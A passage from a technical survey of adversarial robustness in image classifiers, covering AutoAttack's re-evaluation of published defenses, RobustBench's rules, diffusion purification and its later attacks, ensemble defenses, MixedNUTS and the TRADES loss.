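FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat near the current point and calculates the shortest way to reach it. This calculation is exact for the linear cat-and-dog classifier described earlier. The cat picture scored +1.5, and the magnitudes of the 3,072 weights, 0.02 each, add up to 61.44, so the smallest sufficient change moves every pixel value by 1.5/61.44 = 0.0244, or about 6.2/255. A neural network's boundary is curved, so FAB repeats the calculation from each new point. The attack succeeds if the final change is within the limit.

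Square Attack uses no gradients and, unlike SPSA, does not estimate them. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if it lowers the correct class's score relative to the others, repeating this up to 5,000 times per image. It is usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10 but the strongest on MNIST. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, it reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for either version of APGD.

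The combination works because the attacks fail on different networks. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best of the four on the same network. At worst, APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind, Square Attack 70 and FAB 59, while APGD with targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind. The attacks also fool different images on the same network. On one bilateral training network, the strongest single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19%, and all four together reduced it to 29.35%.

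### Re-testing published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most published at leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 networks without random components, it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported. The accuracy was more than 10 points lower for thirteen networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack gave an accuracy 0.03 points higher than the reported figure, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts.

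Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, sixteen ended within 6 points of their claimed robust accuracy. The other nine lost more than 11 points, so their claims were badly wrong. Most of the sixteen were trained with variants of ordinary adversarial training, and their developers had used a reasonable attack that missed adversarial examples for a few images.

For defenses with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and left out FAB, because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise moves them back across it. All nine results were lower than claimed, seven of them by more than 10 points. ME-Net's accuracy fell to 26.3% with adversarial training and 18.2% without it. The fixed test did about as well here as the attack Tramèr and colleagues had designed specifically for ME-Net, which reduced accuracy to 32% and 15%, respectively.

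The table lists six of the large drops on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A range means the developers reported several attacks of at least 100 steps.

| Defense | Claimed robust accuracy | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with targeted DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6–68.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 34.22% |
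| Bilateral training | 59.3–63.7% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 29.35% |
| Restricted hidden space | 32.32% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularization | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 0.26% |

For the four defenses with the highest claims, APGD with cross-entropy gives close to the claimed accuracy. Their accuracy drops sharply only when the loss changes, so more steps with the original loss would not have exposed the problem. The other two defenses were tested with attacks that were too weak even without a change of loss, since APGD with cross-entropy brings their accuracy far below the claim.

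Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, changed how the training examples are made. They altered a whole batch of images at once, without using the labels, to move the network's internal features as far as possible from those of the original batch, rather than raising the loss on each image separately. Their network's accuracy was 70.5% under 20-step PGD and 68.6% under 100 steps, and the small difference suggested that PGD had found nearly all the adversarial examples it could. Their own version of Mądry and colleagues' network had 44.8% accuracy under the same 100-step attack.

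One of Zhang and Wang's own results hinted at a problem. When they switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss and kept the number of steps the same, accuracy fell eight points to 60.6%. In Croce and Hein's test, accuracy was 48.96% under the untargeted DLR attack and 37.29% when the attack targeted each wrong class in turn. The defense had appeared to beat Mądry's method by 24 points, but it was about seven points worse.

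*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (Wang and Zhang, 2018), by the same two researchers, altered the labels as well as the images, moving part of the probability from the correct class to the others. Wang and Zhang had noticed that adversarially trained networks have small gradients, and reasoned that a network with small gradients would be robust. But small gradients can also be a sign of gradient masking.

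Wang and Zhang tested their defense more thoroughly than most. They ran 1,000-step attacks with two losses, and they checked that adversarial examples built on other networks did worse than white-box attacks, which they took as evidence against masking. The defense passed these checks but lost half its claimed accuracy under AutoAttack. One of their results looks suspicious in hindsight, because training against weaker attacks should not normally make a network better at resisting strong ones. With the same training time, a network trained at a limit of 4/255 had 60.1% accuracy against 100-step attacks at 8/255, while one trained at 8/255 had 52.9%.

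*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) builds on another observation about robust networks. It trains a network to have Jacobians (tables of how fast each output changes with each pixel value) that look like images. *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2020) introduced ClusTR, which trains without adversarial examples and instead pulls images with similar content together in the network's feature space. According to its theory, a classifier based on such clusters has a safe distance around each image, but this is little help if the distance is much smaller than 8/255. In AutoAttack's test, ClusTR classified 0.00% of the attacked images correctly, the same as a network with no defense.

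### RobustBench's rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. A fixed test can't handle every design, so they accept only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- **The gradient with respect to the image is generally not zero.** This excludes defenses that round the input, such as thermometer encoding.
- **The same image always gives the same output.** Averaging gradients isn't always enough against randomness, and robust accuracy itself is harder to define when the answer varies.
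- **Classification involves no optimization loop.** Defense-GAN's search for the closest generated picture breaks this rule.

Croce and colleagues argue that uncertified defenses which break these rules often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They restricted entries to keep the leaderboard's figures reliable, and promised to relax the rules once a dependable standard test exists for the excluded designs. Until then, a new defense of an excluded type could work well and still not appear on the leaderboard.

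A new entry needs a public paper, and its developers have to share the network's weights with the maintainers, who run the test themselves. Entries without weights can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

Each entry lists its accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest accuracy that any recorded attack has reached. The leaderboard ranks entries by the second figure. A warning also appears when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. k-Winners-Take-All prompted this rule when its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 restarts.

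### When the standard test flatters a defense

An April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists 98 defended networks. For 16 of them, another attack has brought accuracy below the figure AutoAttack measured. In 11 of these cases, the developers had added the MultiTargeted attack to their own tests, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points. MultiTargeted therefore succeeded on few inputs where AutoAttack had failed. These 11 networks all use ordinary adversarial training with better data or settings.

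The larger corrections mostly concern networks with an unusual component. In three entries, developers added one to a network that already had its own place on the leaderboard, which makes it possible to compare the two:

| Added component | Original network, best known | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
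| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural-ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All three components appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, and all three networks turned out less robust than the originals under further attacks.

MeanSparse replaces internal values that are close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations, along with the gradient an attacker would use to change them. The further attack on MeanSparse combined APGD with BPDA, the method for getting past rounding steps. The neural-ODE defense passes the network's features through a differential equation meant to return slightly altered features to a stable point. The further attack on this defense built adversarial examples on the original network, without the added block, and used them on the defended one. This attack needs no new technique and is a sensible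 first check for any component added to a finished network.

For the other 82 entries, the two figures are equal, which may only mean that nobody has recorded a stronger attack. RobustBench's maintainers worry that developers will adapt their defenses to AutoAttack, so they invite others to submit adaptive attacks.

### What the ranking says about failed defenses

Nineteen of the 98 entries score below Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%, but several were designed for other purposes. Three are fast training methods, including free adversarial training, and one is a compressed network. Another was trained so that its robustness could be proved. Its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and provably at least 32.24%, so its true robustness is known almost exactly, though its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Six more are the failed defenses in the earlier table.

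Nineteen out of 98 is a poor estimate of how often defenses fail. The leaderboard covers a small, non-random sample of the literature on adversarial examples, which had passed 3,000 papers by 2020. Its rules exclude many of the designs that failed in 2018. Developers have little reason to submit a defense that others have broken, and when Croce and Hein asked for networks to test, some developers did not reply or could not supply one. Successful papers can also have several entries, and one 2021 paper on data augmentation has five. These biases probably make defenses look better than they are, but the list doesn't contain enough information to estimate by how much.

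### Measurement in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool, but researchers don't always run all of it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack and uses a quarter of the test images to save computation, and its figures come out about half a point above the leaderboard's. Its comparisons are still fair because it tests every network the same way. But a half-point lead over a figure copied from the leaderboard wouldn't show that a network is more robust.

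Newer tools try to save computation without losing accuracy. *Auto-ART* includes a program that screens networks before the slower attacks begin. It measures how well a network's internal features separate the classes, which takes about a thirtieth as long as an attack. Its ranking agrees with AutoAttack's on roughly nine out of ten pairs of networks. A second check looks for gradient masking, and 92% of the configurations it flagged had it. That figure doesn't measure how many masked networks the check missed, which matters more for a safety check. One independent researcher wrote the program and ran the tests, so these results need confirmation. *Auto-ART* also cites an attack, Margin Decomposition, that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

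AutoAttack measures accuracy at a single limit on the size of the change to an image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest change that fools the network on each image, which gives the accuracy at every limit. If the smallest changes for four images are 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 14/255, accuracy is 75% at a limit of 4/255, 50% at 8/255 and 25% at 12/255.

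Scionis and colleagues used a program to build combinations of attacks from seven algorithms. At each stage, the program added whichever attack, or longer run of an attack, brought the most improvement per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They built the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on 13 other CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images each and up to 12,000 queries per image.

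| Comparison with AutoAttack on 13 networks | ℓ∞ limits | ℓ2 limits |
|---|---|---|
| As strong or stronger at the standard limit | 5 | 13 |
| Average difference in robust accuracy at the standard limit | 0.2 points higher | 1.5 points lower |
| As strong or stronger over the whole range of limits | 10 | 12 |

At the standard ℓ∞ limits, where most claims are made, the new combination did slightly worse than AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack never used more than about 6,700 queries per image on these networks. The usual ℓ∞ accuracy figures are therefore hard to lower further with current gradient attacks. The ℓ2 figures are less reliable: on one ImageNet network, the new combination reduced accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack.

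Rankings also depend on the chosen limit. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as the limit changed. Robustness to one type of change may not carry over to another. The network that ranked first under ℓ∞ kept 66.7% accuracy at 8/255, but only 7.8% when the attacker could instead change pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by any amounts that added up to at most 12. That limit allows a few very large changes, which the network was not trained on.

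Researchers can use the method to reject weak defenses early. More queries can only lower a network's measured accuracy, so if a new defense already does worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, further testing can't reverse the order. The method can't confirm a good result, because all seven algorithms rely on gradients and a defense that hides its gradients could still look robust. Scionis and colleagues would need to add black-box attacks to detect such a defense.

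## Input purification and ensembles as alternatives

RobustBench excludes randomized classifiers and classifiers that run an optimization loop, which rules out many of the main alternatives to adversarial training. Some of these defenses clean each image before classifying it, while others combine the predictions of several networks or of several layers of one network. Their developers choose which attacks to test them against, and the reported accuracy has depended heavily on that choice.

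### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model to clean images. Their defense, DiffPure, works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise step by step.
3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

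The first step computes

noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise

In Nie and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 setting, α is about 0.90. On the brightness scale from 0 to 255, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41, five times the attacker's limit of 8. This noise hides small changes but leaves the larger shapes visible, and the diffusion model rebuilds the picture from those shapes. They proved that clean and altered images become harder to tell apart as the noise grows. But too much noise also hides the object, so an intermediate amount works best.

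DiffPure trains neither its classifier nor its diffusion model on adversarial examples, so the defense isn't tied to one kind of attack. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, it had 70.64% robust accuracy and 89.02% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained network with the same classifier design and no extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy.

An attacker needs the gradient through the whole process, but limited memory makes it hard to compute. Software normally stores every intermediate result to compute a gradient, and a GPU with 40 GB of memory can hold only about 20 denoising steps, far fewer than DiffPure takes. Randomness is another obstacle, because the defense draws new noise at the start and at every denoising step. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that the gradient can vanish or explode over so many steps.

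Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backward from the output instead of storing the intermediate steps. To handle the randomness, they averaged 20 gradients at each attack step (expectation over transformation). The attack was still so slow that they tested only 512 images.

One of their own comparisons gave reason for caution. When they removed the noise with a deterministic version of the same process, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as evidence that randomness strengthens the defense, but it could equally mean that randomness weakened the attack.

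### DiffPure under better gradients

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method gave inaccurate gradients. It is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They instead used a "surrogate process" that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, few enough to compute the gradient directly. The attacker then uses that gradient against the full defense. Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged 20 gradients at each step, or 4,000 gradients per image.

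PGD left DiffPure with 74.38% accuracy when it used adjoint gradients, but only 46.84% when it used the surrogate process. AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with the surrogate process, leaving 63.60% accuracy, possibly because it shortens its steps when the loss stops rising, and the loss can fall by chance when the defense is random.

Lee and Kim also tested three other defenses that clean images and compared their attack with BPDA, which treats the cleaning step as if it returned the image unchanged.

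| Defense on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| ADP, an earlier purifier of a similar kind | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP, which also steers the result toward the input | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO, which predicts clean pixel values locally | 47.18% | 0.00% |

BPDA's approximate gradients were inaccurate enough to make all four defenses look far more robust than they are. They also hid a flaw in GDMP, which steers the cleaned image back toward the input to preserve the object. Under BPDA, this steering made almost no difference to accuracy. Under direct gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without steering, 24.06% with it, and 6.88% with a version that used a different measure of similarity. Steering probably lowers accuracy because it restores the attacker's changes along with the object.

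A wrong gradient can even make a harmful change look like an improvement. SODEF adds a neural-ODE block, like the one on the leaderboard, to a network that had 53.69% accuracy under AutoAttack without it. With adjoint gradients, SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76%. Lee and Kim computed the gradient directly and got 49.28%, so the block made the network easier to fool.

They found the same reversal when they combined purification with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had reported that the two work better together. Under the new attack, one adversarially trained network had 69.03% accuracy on its own, 58.24% behind a purifier that added a moderate amount of noise, and 52.97% when the purifier added more. The purifier may change the image by more than 8/255, the limit the network was trained to withstand.

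Lee and Kim then designed their own purifier. It cleans each image eight times in a row, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last, and averages ten such runs. It kept 55.82% accuracy under their attack, nine points more than DiffPure. An adversarially trained network with the same classifier design kept 66.01% under PGD. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, their purifier kept 42.15%, compared with 39.11% for adversarial training, but the attack used only 20 steps.

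Other papers have confirmed the drop. For DiffPure with a larger classifier, Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29% robust accuracy, and Lee and Kim had measured 51.13%. The attack in *ADBM* (2024), which also proposes a new purifier, reduced it to 45.83%. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also treats the original figures as overestimates.

### Repeated attempts

All of these tests purify the finished adversarial example once and record whether the classifier gets it right. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, objected that this ignores an attacker who submits the same image more than once. If an altered image fools the classifier in 20% of purifications, an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

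Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, adopted this stricter count and also looked for mistakes in the gradients. Earlier attackers had tried to get exact gradients by storing only the image after each denoising step and recomputing the rest when needed. *DiffBreak* found errors in all the implementations it examined. In some, rounding made the backward pass query the diffusion model at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. Others left out the gradient that flows through GDMP-style steering. Most averaged too few random runs, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to 128.

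With corrected gradients and repeated attempts, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This isn't directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.84%, because an image now counts as robust only if every purification leads to the right answer. Kassis and colleagues call testing each image once statistically invalid. That is true for judging an individual image, but the average over a whole test set does estimate how often an attacker with one try succeeds. Which measure matters depends on how many attempts the system allows, which may be unlimited for a spam filter but only a few for a login page.

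Kassis and colleagues also disputed the theory behind purification, which is that a diffusion model turns any noisy input into a natural-looking image and so removes the attacker's changes. The model that estimates the noise is itself a neural network and makes mistakes that an attacker can exploit. They argue that a gradient attack on the whole system mainly steers this network into producing an image the classifier gets wrong. On this view, special techniques for attacking purifiers are counterproductive, and in their tests, standard attacks with correct gradients did better.

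A defender can reduce the problem of repeated attempts by purifying several copies of each image and taking a majority vote. Kassis and colleagues found that this restored some robustness against the usual bounded attacks. They then designed changes that vary smoothly across neighboring pixels, which are harder for noise to mask. These changes reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to about 0% even with voting. The result counts against the broad claim that purification protects against unforeseen attacks, but it doesn't refute claims about the usual limit of 8/255, because these changes were kept within a limit on perceived difference instead.

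*TARO* (2026) responds to the smooth attack with its own purifier. It reports that this purifier remains substantially more robust under the attack than DiffPure, which has 0.0% accuracy even with a newer diffusion model. The purifier also withstood adversarial examples built against DiffPure. But its developers ran these tests themselves, averaging 20 gradients per step, and DiffPure's original figures came from a similar test.

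### The multi-resolution ensemble

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make a network robust by changing how it receives an image. Inspired by the small, constant movements of the human eye, they gave the network four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side, each with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and color.

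They had also noticed that an attack on a network's final answer barely affects its earlier layers. If an altered dog looks like a car to the last layer, the middle layers still mostly respond to a dog. They therefore trained a simple classifier on each layer's output and combined the predictions with a rule called CrossMax:

1. From each predictor's logits, subtract its highest logit.
2. From each class's logits, subtract the highest that any predictor now gives it.
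3. For each class, take the median across predictors, or the third-highest value when the predictors are layers of one network.

Suppose two predictors give ("cat", "dog") logits of (5, 3) and (4, 3), and an attacker has pushed a third predictor's logits to (0, 20). The averages are 3 for "cat" and 8.7 for "dog", so the attacked predictor alone determines the answer. CrossMax turns the three pairs into (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−20, 0), then takes the median for each class. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so the ensemble predicts "cat".

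Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, without any adversarial training. With a little adversarial training, they reported 78% and 51%, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the best leaderboard entries at the time. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, which gives a standard error of almost four points. The lead of four to five points on CIFAR-10 could therefore be chance, even if the attack had been strong enough.

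They also proposed, more unusually, that a network whose adversarial examples look meaningful to people will be robust. Attacks on their network produced changes that people could recognize, such as features of the target animal.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack could work. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the limit, but the attack found one only 60% of the time. A plot of the loss also showed sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when they held the randomness fixed.

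They then trained the defense with the released code and attacked it on 100 images, adding one improvement at a time.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Built on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
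| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop in measured robustness came from removing CrossMax during the attack. CrossMax passes on only a few of the predictors' logits at a time, and the selection changes with the image, so its gradient is a poor guide for an attack. An ordinary average has a smoother gradient, and the adversarial examples found with it also fooled the original ensemble. The changes to the images were often recognizable, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan had said, but the network was still not very robust. ME-Net, one of the defenses that failed in 2020, also combined interpretable changes with low robustness.

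The first version of this re-test contained an error. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from their corrected attack. They now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

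Fort still disputes how weak the defense is. In a preliminary test with a correct limit, a stronger version of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, where adversarial training had already reached 42.67%. The versions behind the highest original claims were never released, so Zhang and colleagues could not attack them. Fort also argues that some successful attacks are not really errors. At a lecture, he showed two altered images, a house that the network called a road and a sea that it called a mountain, and the audience mostly agreed with the network. But they chose from a short list of classes, and two tiny pictures are too few to establish how often this happens.

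### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

MixedNUTS has held up better, and it starts from an adversarially trained network. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, wanted to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. They take one network with high clean accuracy and no robustness and one robust network, and mix their probabilities for each class:

mixed probability = (1 − α) × accurate network + α × robust network

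The weight α must be above one half. An attacker can easily make the accurate network assign a probability of 1 to a wrong class, which adds 1 − α to that class's combined score. The combined prediction is still correct if the robust network's probability for the right class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.67 when α = 0.6.

Suppose the mixture weights the robust network's probabilities by 0.6 and the accurate network's by 0.4. For an attacked image of a cat, the robust network gives "cat" 0.85 and "dog" 0.10, while the accurate network gives "dog" 1. The mixture gives "cat" 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51 and "dog" 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, so the answer stays correct. For an unaltered image of a cat that the robust network gets wrong, with 0.45 for "dog" and 0.40 for "cat", the accurate network gives "cat" 1. The mixture gives "cat" 0.64 and "dog" 0.27, which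 corrects the robust network's error.

This works because robust networks tend to be confident when they are right, even under attack, and less confident when they are wrong. Ordinary networks under attack are often wrong with near-total confidence. Bai and colleagues widen the robust network's confidence gap between right and wrong answers by transforming its logits. They rescale the logits to a common range, push small values toward zero, and raise the rest to a power. For example, squaring and then halving turns logits of 2.0 and 0.5 into 2.0 and 0.125, which widens the gap between them, but turns 1.0 and 0.8 into 0.5 and 0.32, which narrows it. The transformation has only three parameters, which a simple search sets together with α, without retraining either network.

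On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. Adaptive smoothing, an earlier method that needs additional training to set the mixture, has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the best single robust network and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy.

The robustness figures for MixedNUTS come from its developers' own adaptive attack, which they needed because the method uses only the accurate network's top choice, a step that has no useful gradient. There is still good reason to believe the figures. Whenever the robust network keeps its margin above the threshold, changing the accurate network's answer cannot change the mixture's prediction. The mixture can therefore hardly be much weaker than the robust network's margins imply, and researchers already know how to attack robust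 networks well.

MixedNUTS doesn't replace adversarial training, because almost all its robustness comes from the robust network, which someone still has to train first. The mixture improves clean accuracy. If a better robust network appears, users can swap it in and search for new parameters.

### Oscillatory predictive learning

The recent paper *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* claims results that, if correct, would remove the need for adversarial training. It reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, with 86.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training took about 4 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, about 358 times fewer than for one of the leading adversarially trained networks.

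The network's units are oscillators, each of which holds a direction, like the hand of a clock, instead of a single number. The directions start at random and rotate in three rounds per block, each pulled by the image and by neighboring oscillators. If an attacker disturbs a few oscillators, the others are meant to pull them back. The network first trains without labels, learning to predict its own internal representation of one altered view of an image from another view. It then trains on ordinary labeled images.

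The oscillators alone gave 64.98% robust accuracy, and the pretraining alone gave close to zero. The result is also fragile. When the developers let each oscillator move in four dimensions instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Two runs with the same listed settings ended at 75.85% and 30.13%.

The main test was the version of AutoAttack for random classifiers, which runs only two of the usual attacks and averages 20 gradients at each step. PGD with 100 steps and five restarts gave a similar accuracy of 76.10%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left accuracy at 81.81%. Because the gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy more, the developers concluded that the gradients are informative.

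But in another of their tests, adversarial examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the 76.63% measured under the main white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues listed a transferred attack outperforming a white-box attack as a warning sign. The white-box attack is missing adversarial examples, so the true accuracy must be below 76.63%. The developers acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower their figure further.

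The comparison with earlier random defenses is also too favorable. It sets 76.63% against AutoAttack results of 71.29% for DiffPure and 70.47% for Lee and Kim's purifier. Lee and Kim had already reduced those two figures to 51.13% and 55.82% with PGD, which they recommended over AutoAttack for defenses of that kind.

Several obvious tests are still missing. A version with fixed starting angles scored 76.81%, and it has no randomness, so it could be tested against all four attacks in the standard AutoAttack. Nobody has reported attacking a copy with simplified oscillators and then using the results against the original, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. The developers also haven't tried the method on images larger than CIFAR's.

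## Changes to the loss and the training schedule

Adversarial training has improved a good deal since 2018. On an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, the best CIFAR-10 network trained only on the dataset's own images has 58.09% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. New losses and training methods account for part of this gain, but more than half comes from running the original method with better settings. Papers that compared a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one credited the new method with the gain from tuning as well as its own.

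### TRADES

One of the most successful new losses is TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the errors a network makes under attack into two groups:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of images that the network gets right when they are unaltered but that a permitted change can push across the boundary between classes. A network with 85% clean accuracy and 53% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 32%.

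Training can't reduce either error directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. For natural error, the usual loss is a good substitute. For boundary error, consider a network with two classes whose answer is the sign of a score f. An image x counts toward the boundary error only if some permitted x′ has a score that is zero or has the opposite sign, which makes the product f(x)f(x′) zero or negative. In that case the quantity

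max( 1 − f(x)f(x′)/λ, 0 )

is at least 1 for any positive λ, and it is never below 0 for other images. Its average over all images, taking the worst x′ for each, is therefore at least as large as the boundary error. Reducing this average pushes down an upper limit on the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues proved that no tighter limit holds for every classifier and every set of data.

Their proof covers only two classes. For more classes they used a loss of the same form, without a proof:

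loss = −log p_y(x) + β × max over x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the unaltered image, p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class, and β is a weight that the user chooses. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + … + pₙ log(pₙ/qₙ)

Suppose network A gives an unaltered picture of a cat the probabilities 0.80 for "cat", 0.15 for "dog" and 0.05 for "car", and an attack changes them to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. The first term is −log 0.80 = 0.22. The KL term is 0.80 × log(0.80/0.50) + 0.15 × log(0.15/0.45) + 0 = 0.21. With β = 6, the loss is 0.22 + 6 × 0.21 = 1.49. Network B is less confident on the unaltered picture, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, but its probabilities under attack are the same as A's.

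| Loss on the cat picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 1.49 | 0.64 |

The original method computes the loss only on the altered picture, and the two networks get the same loss. Under TRADES, the more confident network A has the lower loss when β is small, and the steadier network B has the lower loss when β is large.

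During training, PGD increases the KL term instead of the usual loss. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because the KL term and its gradient are both zero at the original. Adversarial logit pairing had also pulled the outputs for the clean and adversarial images together, but it built its adversarial examples with the usual loss. The KL term doesn't involve the label, so robust self-training can apply it to unlabeled images, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes.

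On a small CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. A larger network with β = 6 had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD. Zhang and colleagues compared the PGD result with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. AutoAttack later measured 53.08% for the TRADES network, so most of its robustness was real, but that result doesn't show whether the new loss produced the 9.57-point lead.

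### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Zhang and colleagues built their loss around a trade-off between natural and robust error, which they illustrated with points on a line. The line is divided into segments of length ε, whose labels alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker who can move a point by ε can always reach a neighboring segment. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong on half the points, with or without an attack.

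Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave an example that looks more like image classification. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time.
- Many weak features each equal a small number η times the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

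When η = 0.03, each of the 10,000 weak features is almost useless alone, but their average is 0.03 times the label with a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift this average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. The strong feature keeps its sign under this attack, since it only moves from 1 to 0.94, but it gives only 95% accuracy.

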